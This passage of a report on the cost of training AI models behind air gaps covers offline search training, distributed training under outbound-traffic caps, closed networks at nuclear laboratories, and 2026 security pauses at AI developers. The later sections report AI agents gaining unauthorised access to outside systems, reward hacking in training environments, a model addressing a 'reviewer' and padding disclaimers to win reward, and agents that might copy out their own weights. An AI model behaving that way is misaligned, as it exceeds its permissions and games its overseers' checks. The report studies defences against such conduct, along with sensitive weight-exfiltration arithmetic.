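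A stored corpus can also produce misleading rewards when its pages and the expected answers have different dates. Suppose a question asks who runs a company, and the corpus is from 2018 but the expected answer is from 2024. An agent that guesses the newer name is rewarded, while one that reads the page correctly is not. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, avoided this by creating about 3,600 linked documents on fictional people and organisations. They kept a link between two documents only if at least 5 of 15 test queries found the second one, which ensured that an agent could solve every question by searching.

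An agent with 7 billion weights trained in this world scored 42.7 percent on GAIA with live search, while ASearcher, an agent trained on the live web, scored 38.8 percent. The gap is only four of the 103 questions. On xbench-DeepSearch, another research test, the gap was much larger, 49 percent to 32 percent. The two agents again differed in more than their access to the web.

| Study | Weights | Offline substitute | Score with live search | Score of a web-trained agent | Same training method? |
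|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Simulated search engine | 40.9% | 39.5% | Mostly |
| Yan and colleagues | 7 billion | Copy of Wikipedia | 48.8% | 50.7% | Yes |
| Qu and colleagues | 4 billion | 32 million real pages | 71.3% | 63.9% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | 3,600 invented documents | 42.7% | 38.8% | No |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the tests and scoring rules differ, even for GAIA.

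Agents can also learn offline by imitating recorded searches. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model with 120 billion weights answer questions by searching a stored corpus of 15 million documents. They then trained a model with 30 billion weights on about 55,000 of the larger model's successful attempts. The smaller model's score rose from 10.6 to 26.3 percent on the live version of BrowseComp and from 20.8 to 54.8 percent on the stored version.

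The stored test gave scores about twice as high as the live test, both before and after training. One likely reason is that the right pages are easier to find in a small collection that is certain to contain them. The stored test also leaves out a third of the questions. A developer that tested its agents only inside an isolated cluster could easily overestimate how well they would work on the live web.

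*OffSeeker* (2026) makes the stronger claim that offline training is enough for advanced research agents. Its agent learned from pairs of better and worse recorded attempts and scored 13.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions. According to the paper, this equals or exceeds the scores of several agents trained online, including WebExplorer-8B. But Qu and colleagues list WebExplorer-8B at 17.3 percent on the same test. This conflict is a reason to give more weight to the comparison by Yan and colleagues, who ran both kinds of training themselves.

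### Where the substitutes fall short

The evidence is less favourable for agents that operate websites by clicking buttons and filling in forms. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes an agent trained in a web world model, a language model that predicts what page will appear after each action. The researchers tested four versions of the agent on 150 tasks, three times each, in both the simulation and a real browser. Depending on the version, 36 to 52 percent of attempts succeeded only in the simulation, and at most 2.4 percent succeeded only in the browser.

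Lenient scoring explains only a small part of this gap. A language model judged the simulated attempts, while the browser attempts had to pass a stricter check, but the same model accepted only about 8 to 10 percent of the browser attempts that had failed that check. The browser also rejected commands in the wrong format, which a simulator may treat as if they were correct. An agent can therefore learn habits in simulation that fail on a real website.

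*DynaWeb* (2026) combines imagined page sequences with recordings of experts using real sites. A developer with an isolated cluster could bring in such recordings through its staging area, but they don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent can try different actions on a self-hosted website, though somebody has to build and maintain the site.

Other researchers still prefer to train on the live web. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on real websites using screenshots. It achieved the best results of any open-source agent on several tests on live websites. The paper does not establish how much of this came from the live training, but the results suggest that developers may have reasons to keep using real sites. The paper also warns that changes to websites can make old and new test results hard to compare.

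An agent trained offline therefore gets less current information, less variety and less practice with services that change or fail. Current information is the easiest to restore, because the developer can deliver new pages every day through a one-way link. Variety depends on the size of the corpus. Practice with unreliable services is harder to supply, because the developer would have to predict the failures and build them into the simulation. The offline search agents in these experiments had at most 30 billion weights, so these effects could be larger or smaller for a frontier model.

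### How several sites train one model

In ordinary training across several sites, each site works on different examples, and the sites average their gradients at every step so that their copies of the model stay identical. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a model with 671 billion weights has about 1.34 terabytes of gradients. If a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send about 134 gigabytes per second and receive the same amount.

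DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, reduces this traffic by letting the copies drift apart for a while:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the last exchange.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second optimizer applies the averaged change to the shared starting point, and all sites continue from the result.

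With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send about a five-hundredth as much data in total. But every exchange still includes a number for every weight, so the link must handle just as much data at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduces these peaks in three ways. The sites exchange different parts of the model at different times, continue training during each transfer, and use fewer bits for each number. In tests on models with billions of weights, this cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 with similar model quality. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, puts the saving from such methods at a factor of 1,000 or more.

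Reducing traffic does not guarantee that the chips stay busy. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that, in tests, ordinary DiLoCo kept the chips calculating only 36 percent of the time on a link of 100 megabits per second, and 53 percent at 200. Continuing to train during the exchange barely helped. The original method's recommended limit is for updates to arrive at most five steps late, because longer delays damage the model. On a slow link, those five steps finish long before the data arrives. When the researchers trained during the exchange without sending the model in separate parts, training became unstable and diverged.

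Slow or broken sites cause further delays. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out that even the streaming version makes all sites keep the same pace, so one failure can stop the whole run.

### Why the savings do not satisfy an outbound cap

Cutting traffic by a factor of 1,000 is far too little to meet the caps that would protect a model's weights. If stealing the weights must take at least a year, the cluster may send out only one copy's worth of data per year. Ordinary training with 10-second steps sends out 8,640 copies' worth of gradients per day, or about 3.2 million per year, so the developer would have to cut traffic by that factor.

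| Reduction in traffic | Remaining traffic compared with the cap |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 million times too high |
| 100 times | 32,000 times too high |
| 1,000 times | 3,200 times too high |
| One full exchange per day | 365 times too high |

To fit one exchange per day under the cap, the sites would have to compress each 16-bit number to an average of 0.04 bits. Compressing each number to 4 bits, which is more common, would leave the traffic at 91 times the cap.

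The updates are also sensitive. An attacker who knows the starting weights and the rule for applying updates, and who intercepts every update from the first day, can add them up and rebuild the model. Encryption can protect the updates from someone who taps the cable, but an attacker who controls the sending computer can use the same link to send the weights instead.

LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, could come much closer to fitting under the daily cap of 11 gigabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention it as a possible way around limits on traffic. For a model with 2 trillion weights, an update to 0.1 percent of them takes up 4 gigabytes, about a third of the cap, so two sites could exchange one update a day. Staff would first have to carry the complete model to the second site on encrypted drives. It is uncertain whether training so few weights can teach a model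 as much as a long frontier run normally does.

### Carrying updates between sites

The SL5 Task Force's idea of daily courier deliveries would provide enough capacity for full updates, but the delay is a problem. A 4-terabyte update fits on a single drive, and delivering one a day moves as much data as a continuous 370-megabit-per-second connection.

If each step takes 10 seconds, a site completes 8,640 steps in a day. That is 17 times the interval in the test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin and 288 times the 30 steps that *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lists as a setting from the original streaming method. The copies could drift much further apart than in those experiments, and averaging them might then work badly. If the sites train for 24 hours and then wait 6 hours for a courier to deliver the drives, they lose a fifth of their time. If they keep training during those 6 hours, the update arrives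 2,160 steps late, and the recommended maximum is five.

Reinforcement learning, for which the task force suggested couriers, fits a daily schedule better because the weights change less often while agents spend much of their time generating answers and using tools. Qu and colleagues' whole run took just over 700 steps. If a step in a larger run took 10 minutes, a site would complete 144 steps a day, within the range that DiLoCo experiments have tested. However, those experiments used ordinary next-token training, and reinforcement learning may react differently.

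A developer could also generate attempts at one site and train on them at another, but the attempts would then come from a copy of the model that was at least a day old. Qu and colleagues found that even slightly outdated attempts can harm training. When they used each batch for several updates instead of one, the reward rose faster at first but later declined, and the GAIA score was 66.8 percent instead of 68.9. A full day's delay could have a larger effect.

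Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether several encryption devices in a row could make a long-distance network connection safe enough for these exchanges. If so, the sites could avoid the courier's delay. But the connection would have to be exempt from the outbound cap, so the developer would lose the protection it relies on if its other defences fail.

### The cost of encrypted computation

The draft requires chips to encrypt the data they send to each other and to hide their memory from the server. Some commercial chips already offer part of this protection under the name confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues consider it insufficient. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check code, and the commercial designs do not protect against physical attacks. In a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, the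 AI chip controls its own memory, and its security does not depend on the main processor.

Measurements on commercial chips would therefore not fully show how much the draft's requirements would reduce performance. Measurements taken while a model is answering questions would be even less useful for training, because the chips exchange much less data. In a small test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, two connected servers exchanged an average of about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second when answering questions. If encryption slows the links between chips, it will slow training far more than answering questions. A realistic estimate requires a test on a large group of chips training one model together, with every connection encrypted.

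## What air-gapped work costs in classified and other closed networks

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, run supercomputers on classified networks separated from the internet. Their staff bring in data and code, take out results and get broken machines repaired, as the staff of an isolated AI cluster would have to. Military software teams work under similar rules. The experience of both groups gives some idea of the everyday delays, although most of the evidence comes from user guides, announcements and personal recollections.

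### Moving files at Livermore

Users at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory normally bring files into the classified network over a one-way link, according to the lab's published instructions for transferring files between its open and classified networks. They copy a file to a server on the open network, and it typically reaches the classified network within 10 to 15 minutes. For very large deliveries, operators write the files to tape and carry the tape across.

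Files also normally leave the network on tape. An authorised reviewer called a derivative classifier must first inspect each file and confirm that it contains nothing classified.

| | In by one-way link | In by tape | Out by tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the user's access | Computer coordinator, once | Computer coordinator, once | Division or department head, every year |
| Who checks each file | The user | The user | A derivative classifier |
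| Usual time | 10 to 15 minutes | Up to about 4 hours | 1 to 2 hours after the review |
| Permitted files | Any | Any | Text only, with a separate process for images and films |
| System capacity | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes | 3 terabytes |

The guide gives no time for the review, which may well be the longest part. Files under review wait in an area of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's system that users cannot see or change, so they cannot swap a file after the classifier has read it. The application form for the service, *File Interchange Service (FIS)*, also requires the user's clearance level and an approved plan.

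Even harmless output may need a review. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* requires staff who are unsure how secret information is to mark it at the highest level the system is approved for, and to keep that marking until a derivative classifier has looked at it.

Livermore's inbound transfer times would hardly slow a training run. ByteDance's one-month run had 31 restarts for code or data changes. At 15 minutes each, the transfers for these would take less than 8 hours in total, and most could happen while training continued. But Livermore's service is fast partly because the laboratory leaves virus protection to users, so its figures do not show how long the screening in the SL5 draft would take.

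Livermore's rules for outbound transfers are stricter than a developer needs if it only wants to protect weights. A reviewer has to read each file because a single sentence can reveal a nuclear secret. With a cap on outbound data, an engineer could send out a short error log immediately, but a developer that also wanted to protect its algorithms would need reviews more like Livermore's.

The service also has smaller inconveniences. It changes hyphens and spaces in file names to underscores, which could break a program that looks for a file by its original name. Users can avoid this by packing their files into an archive. The one-way link also sends no message when a file arrives, so users have to check for it themselves.

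### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from all three laboratories share. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that the model would be o1 or another from the same series, and that Microsoft would help install it. In May, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed security brought the weights of a later model, o3, in locked metal briefcases, according to Joshua Keating's 2026 Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which he wrote after visiting the laboratory.

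About four months passed between the announcement and the delivery. Neither OpenAI nor Vox explains how much of that time went to security rather than to contracts, technical preparation or the change of model, so the four months don't measure the delay an air gap causes.

The weights may not have crossed an air gap in May. Vox dates Venado's move to a classified network to August, three months after the briefcases arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3, which is consistent with the move happening before or after the weights arrived. If Vox has the dates right, the guards were there to protect OpenAI's property in transit.

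In its first year, Venado served open research on materials, disease and energy grids. Isolating it cut off a number of these projects while they were still under way. According to Vox, this was a big reason Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. An AI developer might likewise have to pay for a second cluster if some of its researchers could not enter the closed network.

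The researchers inside use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use a chatbot, and the laboratory's head of high-performance computing told Vox he was surprised how quickly they came to depend on it. But this is inference, not training, so OpenAI could deliver o3 in a single visit, and the laboratory can keep using the same weights until it wants a newer model.

### Preparing on open machines

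Staff can do part of their work before it reaches a classified machine. At Livermore, Tuolumne, a supercomputer for unclassified science, stands next to the classified El Capitan, according to ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*. Programs that contain no secrets can run on Tuolumne, where getting outside help is much easier.

A new machine may need a lot of preparation. *Trinity*, by Hemmert, Rajan and colleagues, describes an older example, a supercomputer that Los Alamos and Sandia bought from the manufacturer Cray for nuclear weapons simulations. In 2015, staff tested its speed with an open-source version of one of Sandia's simulation programs. Administrators at Los Alamos also installed early versions of Cray's management software and reported bugs directly to the programmers, who could fix them before the final version went into use.

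Even so, Trinity's fast checkpoint storage needed several months of testing at Los Alamos before it worked correctly with the job scheduler. Trinity was the first machine to use this storage on a large scale, and Hemmert and colleagues do not blame security rules for the delay. An AI developer should expect similar trouble with any new cluster, open or closed, and could save time by finishing these tests before cutting the outside connection and bringing in valuable weights.

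### Repairing machines that the supplier cannot reach

When a supercomputer fails, the supplier normally asks for logs and configuration files, and some customers let its engineers log in remotely. A closed site can't allow this. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which took over Cray and built Venado, developed a diagnostic tool that is also meant to work at disconnected sites. Cush, Schmit and Accola, in *Reducing Mean Time to Resolution (MTTR) for Complex HPC-Based Systems*, describe how it works:

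1. An administrator enters one command, and the tool collects the logs, configuration details and, if necessary, copies of the machine's memory.
2. It stores them on the machine in a form that local staff can search with ordinary commands. It also keeps earlier collections, so that staff can check what has changed since the machine last worked properly.
3. A connected customer can send HPE an exact copy or give its engineers remote access. A closed site can keep everything inside and send out only a small file with the main facts about the system, by whatever method its rules permit.

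HPE wanted to reduce how often an engineer has to ask again because a customer misunderstood a request or sent incomplete data. Each repeated request causes a longer delay at a closed site. If a fault takes five exchanges with the supplier under Livermore's rules, each outbound file spends 1 to 2 hours in transit and each reply 15 minutes, so transport alone adds about 6 to 11 hours. The five classification reviews add more time.

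Cush and colleagues are describing their own product, and they do not measure how much time it saves. An AI developer could not send out copies of memory at all, so it would need either the supplier's specialists to come to the site or its own staff who could do the same work. Stationing a few of the chip supplier's engineers inside permanently would avoid most of the exchanges.

### Software teams on closed networks

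The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, has separate unclassified and classified platforms for developing software. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that, for years, moving data between unclassified and classified networks often meant burning CDs by hand. In June 2025, the agency announced that it had been approved to use an Amazon system that transfers the data electronically through a controlled gateway.

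Source code fits easily on a CD, but a 60-terabyte training corpus would fill about 86,000 CDs. The announcement promotes the new service and gives no transfer times for either method, so it is weak evidence about delays. It does show that a large organisation with demanding security rules used an awkward manual process for years. An AI developer that closed its network without preparing a gateway could end up relying on a similar process.

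Individual developers' accounts are also anecdotal. One developer who worked for about six years on an air-gapped network in the Israeli military found it annoying but feasible, and thought many things could make it more comfortable. The developer also recalled that colleagues kept the network's secrets because they understood why secrecy mattered. The account includes no comparison with a similar team on an open network, and someone who stayed for six years may have minded the restrictions less than others.

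Programmers now also rely on AI coding tools, many of which run on their suppliers' computers. To use one inside a closed network, a company would need an agreement with the supplier and enough chips to run the tool, and it would have to repeat this for every other outside product its engineers depend on. AI developers have an advantage because they can run their own models inside the network, as Los Alamos runs OpenAI's. They would still have to replace the editors, search tools and other services used with the model.

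### Filtering outbound traffic at a payments company

A company that stays connected but restricts where data may go has a different burden. Greg Aumann, a security engineer at the payments company Block, set up such controls on Amazon's cloud. The environment sends out about 25 terabytes a day from nearly 200 private networks in six regions, according to a summary of his *Challenges implementing egress controls in a large AWS environment* (2025).

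The controls check traffic against lists of permitted destinations. Building and updating these lists was one of the main difficulties, because a program that needs an unlisted service stops working properly. The controls also produced enormous volumes of logs. Aumann adds in the talk's abstract that Amazon's services had limits and caused unexpected problems at this scale. However, he found that the controls could save money in some circumstances.

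Block's traffic is about 2,300 times the 11-gigabyte daily cap calculated earlier for a 4-terabyte model. A training cluster under that cap would need far fewer outside connections, so its lists would be much shorter. Block is a better comparison for the ordinary office and research networks that an AI developer would keep separate from the closed network, since engineers on those ordinary networks try new services all the time.

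### How far the comparison carries

Nuclear simulation programs change more slowly than training code. The laboratories ordered Trinity with two kinds of processor, delivered in successive years, so that existing programs could run on the first while programmers adapted them for the second. Waiting several hours for each change matters little in a year-long project, but much more in a training run with a change almost every day.

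Transfer times like Livermore's could also waste much more computing time at an AI developer than they do at Livermore. Los Alamos and Sandia wanted Trinity mainly to run several large jobs at once, so if one job waits for a file, others can use the machine. A frontier training run may occupy a whole cluster, so no other job can use the chips while it waits.

Staffing also differs, because people who use Livermore's classified machines already have security clearances, while AI developers hire internationally. OpenAI had some cleared researchers in 2025 who were to review how the national laboratories used its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. That review needs far fewer people than training a frontier model.

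AI developers can spend more than the laboratories and, unlike them, can design the closed network around training from the start. Livermore's one-way system holds 1 terabyte, so Llama 3's text corpus would have to pass through in about 60 loads, but that limit is specific to Livermore's installation. A developer could buy a larger system, keep copies of public software inside the network and pay reviewers to work at night.

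The laboratories are also starting to use the same software as AI companies. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes a prototype language model called Chandler, which the three laboratories trained together while each kept its own data. After each phase of training, they exchanged and averaged the weights. They used Nvidia's NVFlare to coordinate the sites and Meta's Torchtitan to train the model, both open source. The laboratories' executives had to sign a memorandum before the weights could move between sites.

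Sandia Lab News does not report that Chandler trained on classified networks, and it gives no figures for delays. But the government agency that funds the work expects to train and regularly retrain models on classified data. If the laboratories do this behind an air gap, records of how long their code changes and repairs take would be much better evidence for AI developers than the laboratories' experience with nuclear simulations.

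## What AI developers have installed and what delays they have accepted

Anthropic and OpenAI have described network restrictions they installed in 2025 and 2026, and training they stopped while they improved security. Their accounts concern connected clusters with tighter controls, and none describes a frontier model trained behind an air gap. The accounts give some idea of how much inconvenience and delay a developer will accept, although Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may behave differently.

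### Anthropic's limit on outbound traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets these levels according to how dangerous a model's abilities could be. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could no longer rule it out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. Many follow established practice at other companies, but Anthropic considered one more unusual and experimental. It limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights.

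The limit works together with monitoring, because security systems can notice and block the unusual traffic created by copying several terabytes quickly, while copying slowly gives the defender more time to discover the intrusion in other ways. In its announcement, Anthropic called the controls preliminary. It expected to eventually set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being noticed, even after taking over many other systems.

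This goal permits more outbound traffic than the hardware cap in the SL5 Task Force's draft, which should work even if nobody notices the theft. If Anthropic expected to discover any intruder within 30 days, it could allow about 133 gigabytes a day for the 4-terabyte model in the earlier calculations, 12 times the cap that makes theft take a year. Engineers could then export the full hardware measurements of a 10,000-GPU cluster, which would exceed the stricter cap. But if the monitoring failed, a thief would have the whole model in a month, or in less than four days if they compressed it eightfold. Anthropic did not publish its actual limit with the ASL-3 measures, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

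Setting the limit also improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and by which routes. Any developer would need to know this before capping its outbound traffic. Anthropic also saw the limit as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

### New rules for staff

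Under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, employees who need access to model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Work computers block programs that Anthropic has not approved. According to an Anthropic risk report, by February 2026 people with special privileges on its cloud systems had to log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also rejected requests from outside approved network locations, even if the sender had a valid password or key.

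Anthropic also tightened its rules for code that handles weights or security. Some changes need additional reviews, and programmers must sign every change cryptographically. The signatures show who made each change, which is a weaker control than having chips check signatures, as in the SL5 draft. Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic reported that the rules did not significantly slow its engineers, but it published no measurements.

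That claim may not apply to experiments, even if it is accurate. By February 2026, a Claude model was checking whether code changes matched their descriptions. Anthropic noted that these checks mainly covered infrastructure code, because researchers added their own code to the main codebase less consistently. The SL5 draft would extend review to research code that runs on protected weights.

One of Anthropic's measures addresses the accidental connections that RAND's expert described on classified networks. When engineers change the infrastructure code, automatic tests can check that two machines meant to be kept separate still cannot communicate. An isolated cluster would need many such tests.

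### Attackers outside the standard

ASL-3 security covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorist organisations and government hackers who attack many targets at once. It excludes attacks by government programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes attacks by about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws.

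Many employees are also outside the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic distinguishes basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time. ASL-3 covers only basic insiders. Until May 2025, the Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A revision on 14 May, the same month that ASL-3 came into use, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version history, 2026).

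The engineers who supervise and debug a training run need access that puts them in the excluded group. Anthropic applies controls to them, such as requiring a second person's approval, but does not claim that these would stop a determined thief among them. ASL-3 is less demanding on this point than RAND's SL3, which should stop disgruntled employees. The restrictions in the SL5 draft that slow research most, such as escorts and the ban on interactive coding, are partly meant to stop insiders and states. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 therefore cannot show how much those restrictions would delay research.

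In February 2026, Anthropic still excluded states and sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security was meant to stop. It wrote that defending against them would require more investment in security than it had made so far.

### A trial of air-gapped work

Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026. It reported that implementing ASL-3 had been feasible overall, and that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards. Similar standards do not necessarily include similar limits on network traffic. Anthropic had also found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations by itself. A public roadmap now sets out the company's own goals.

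The first roadmap, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), listed possible research projects for extreme security. One was a very small simulation of a secure research environment, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic wanted to see how its most important work would function under these conditions and how much productivity it would lose. Another would have had researchers use models only through a controlled interface, even during training, so that they never handled the weights directly. This resembles the approved functions in RAND's SL3.

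Anthropic chose the secure-environment project in April and planned to finish an inventory of components, with a first analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September and put the staff and resources into general security improvements first. It also wrote that, after initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Two years from then is May 2028, so this does not necessarily conflict with the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. But Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, in which case isolation would arrive after the models that most need it.

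The prototype was ready by the end of September. In its October update, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had:

- built environments in which it ran its own workloads to test the loss of productivity;
- examined the systems that would take longest to change before air-gapped work was possible;
- compiled a list of the controls it would need, and begun to install them in the systems it actually uses.

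Anthropic prioritized other work and paid little attention to the physical security it had originally planned to include. It also published no figure for the productivity loss. Its tests still come closer than any other published work to measuring that loss, because a frontier developer ran its own workloads under restrictions designed for extreme security. But the tests are prototypes, originally planned for a very small scale, and would not reveal problems that appear only on thousands of chips.

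Anthropic plans next to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Nevo also recommended isolating finished models first. Anthropic already has some experience with closed networks through Claude Gov, versions of its models for national security work that run in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret information. Users need a security clearance and must work from approved networks. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor their use of the models, although it monitors ordinary use for signs of abuse. A developer that isolated its own research would have to bring its monitoring systems inside the network to avoid a similar gap.

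### Closing connections on research clusters

Anthropic had meanwhile set the computing clusters it already used to block all outbound traffic by default. This was part of a company-wide effort, led by its security team from April 2026, that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons for the effort: Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing quickly.

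Anthropic still needs the bandwidth limit because an attacker can misuse any permitted connection. It did not publish how many exceptions it allows or how long staff wait for one, so outsiders cannot tell whether maintaining the list is as difficult as it was at Block, the payments company.

OpenAI restricted its research clusters later and more suddenly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in security tests had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to its own incident:

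1. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from generating output in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access.
2. It restored a more limited and secure way to execute code fairly quickly.
3. It then examined each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for model-written code and for software that an attacker could take over through a model's output. It also uses several controls to keep riskier workloads off the internet, so that one compromised program cannot by itself connect to the internet or to other internal networks. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent access rights.

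These measures isolate individual workloads within a cluster, while the SL5 draft would isolate the whole network. OpenAI does not mention a limit on total outbound data. Its approach could still make it easier to isolate the whole network later, because each workload that runs without the internet removes one reason for an outside connection.

OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the value of delayed research, which may well have been larger.

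### Reviewing training environments

Anthropic's experience with reinforcement learning gives some evidence of how much work it takes to check what enters a training run. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could review them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, and problems appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. Most of these problems concerned training quality. Some tasks were broken, and others let the model earn a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

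In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments in its main training mix for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software that runs them and the process for reviewing them. During this time, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments, which had to be repaired and pass a new review before a training run could use them.

An isolated network would add a security check to these quality checks. The earlier estimate for text assumed that software would flag 0.1 percent of documents, and Anthropic flagged environments at 100 times that rate. The two rates measure different faults, and there are far fewer environments than documents, but an environment contains code and takes longer to examine than a page of text. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they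 should have. A human security check would therefore add delay and could still miss problems.

The freeze also shows that a developer can go a few weeks without changing its environments. But Anthropic used the time to repair a system that was under strain, and then resumed the changes. A permanent review process would have to keep up with new environments.

An earlier case shows why staff need to see what a model writes. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, was addressing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and trained again. Engineers could have found these habits in sampled text, which is small enough to send out under a cap on outbound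 traffic. The SL5 draft would have required review and approval of the changes to the environments, which could have added to the three days lost.

### The delays of 2026

The interruptions varied in what they stopped and why:

| Developer | Work affected | Duration | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month from April | Faulty tasks and scoring |
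| Anthropic | Most new product features | From April until early summer for most teams | Outside attackers, more agents and fast-growing infrastructure |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Agents' unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Agents' unauthorised actions and hacking ability |
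| OpenAI | Work on its model Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, with much still paused on 18 August | Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Safety and security of the training setup |

In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, more than a small developer could spare, to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent two to three months on the effort, the company gave up 25 to 38 engineer-years of their usual work, not counting the researchers.

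Anthropic's pause in the summer was narrower, covering only the higher-risk environments for models it had not yet released. The company used the time to build a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of its environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for an improved classifier.

OpenAI slowed down both because of the incident and because tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, so other research on Astra had to wait longer.

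According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted once the new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. The Associated Press reported later that month that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, so the table does not include all of the company's delays for the year.

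### Short pauses and permanent slowdowns

A two-week pause takes up about 4 percent of a year, while a permanent slowdown of 10 percent would take up more than five weeks every year. OpenAI's willingness to stop for two weeks therefore does not show that it would accept a slowdown of that size. A milder slowdown could take up almost the same amount of time each year as the pause. The earlier estimate for a run like Llama 3 405B, with 15 hours of waiting at each of three failures, was a loss of 3.5 percent, or about 13 days a year.

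Even this comparison overstates what OpenAI gave up. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause, and engineers could use the idle chips for testing. In an isolated cluster, the delays would affect the main run. Managers could also work towards ending the pauses, for example by meeting a list of security requirements, but air-gapped work has no such end point. Staff who put up with a difficult month may not accept the same conditions for years.

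Both companies also slowed parts of their training in the same summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as the dates suggest. If only one isolated its clusters, it would be delayed while its rival continued at full speed. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, but does not commit it to accepting a competitive loss.

Most of the pauses were not meant to prevent theft. OpenAI says a model like Astra could cause serious harm in two ways, through malicious people using it or by taking unauthorised actions itself. A cap on outbound traffic would slow an agent that tried to copy out its own weights, but it does little against other unauthorised actions, since an agent can break into another company's computer with a small amount of traffic. Sandbox barriers contain the agent's code but may not stop a thief who controls other machines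 in the cluster.

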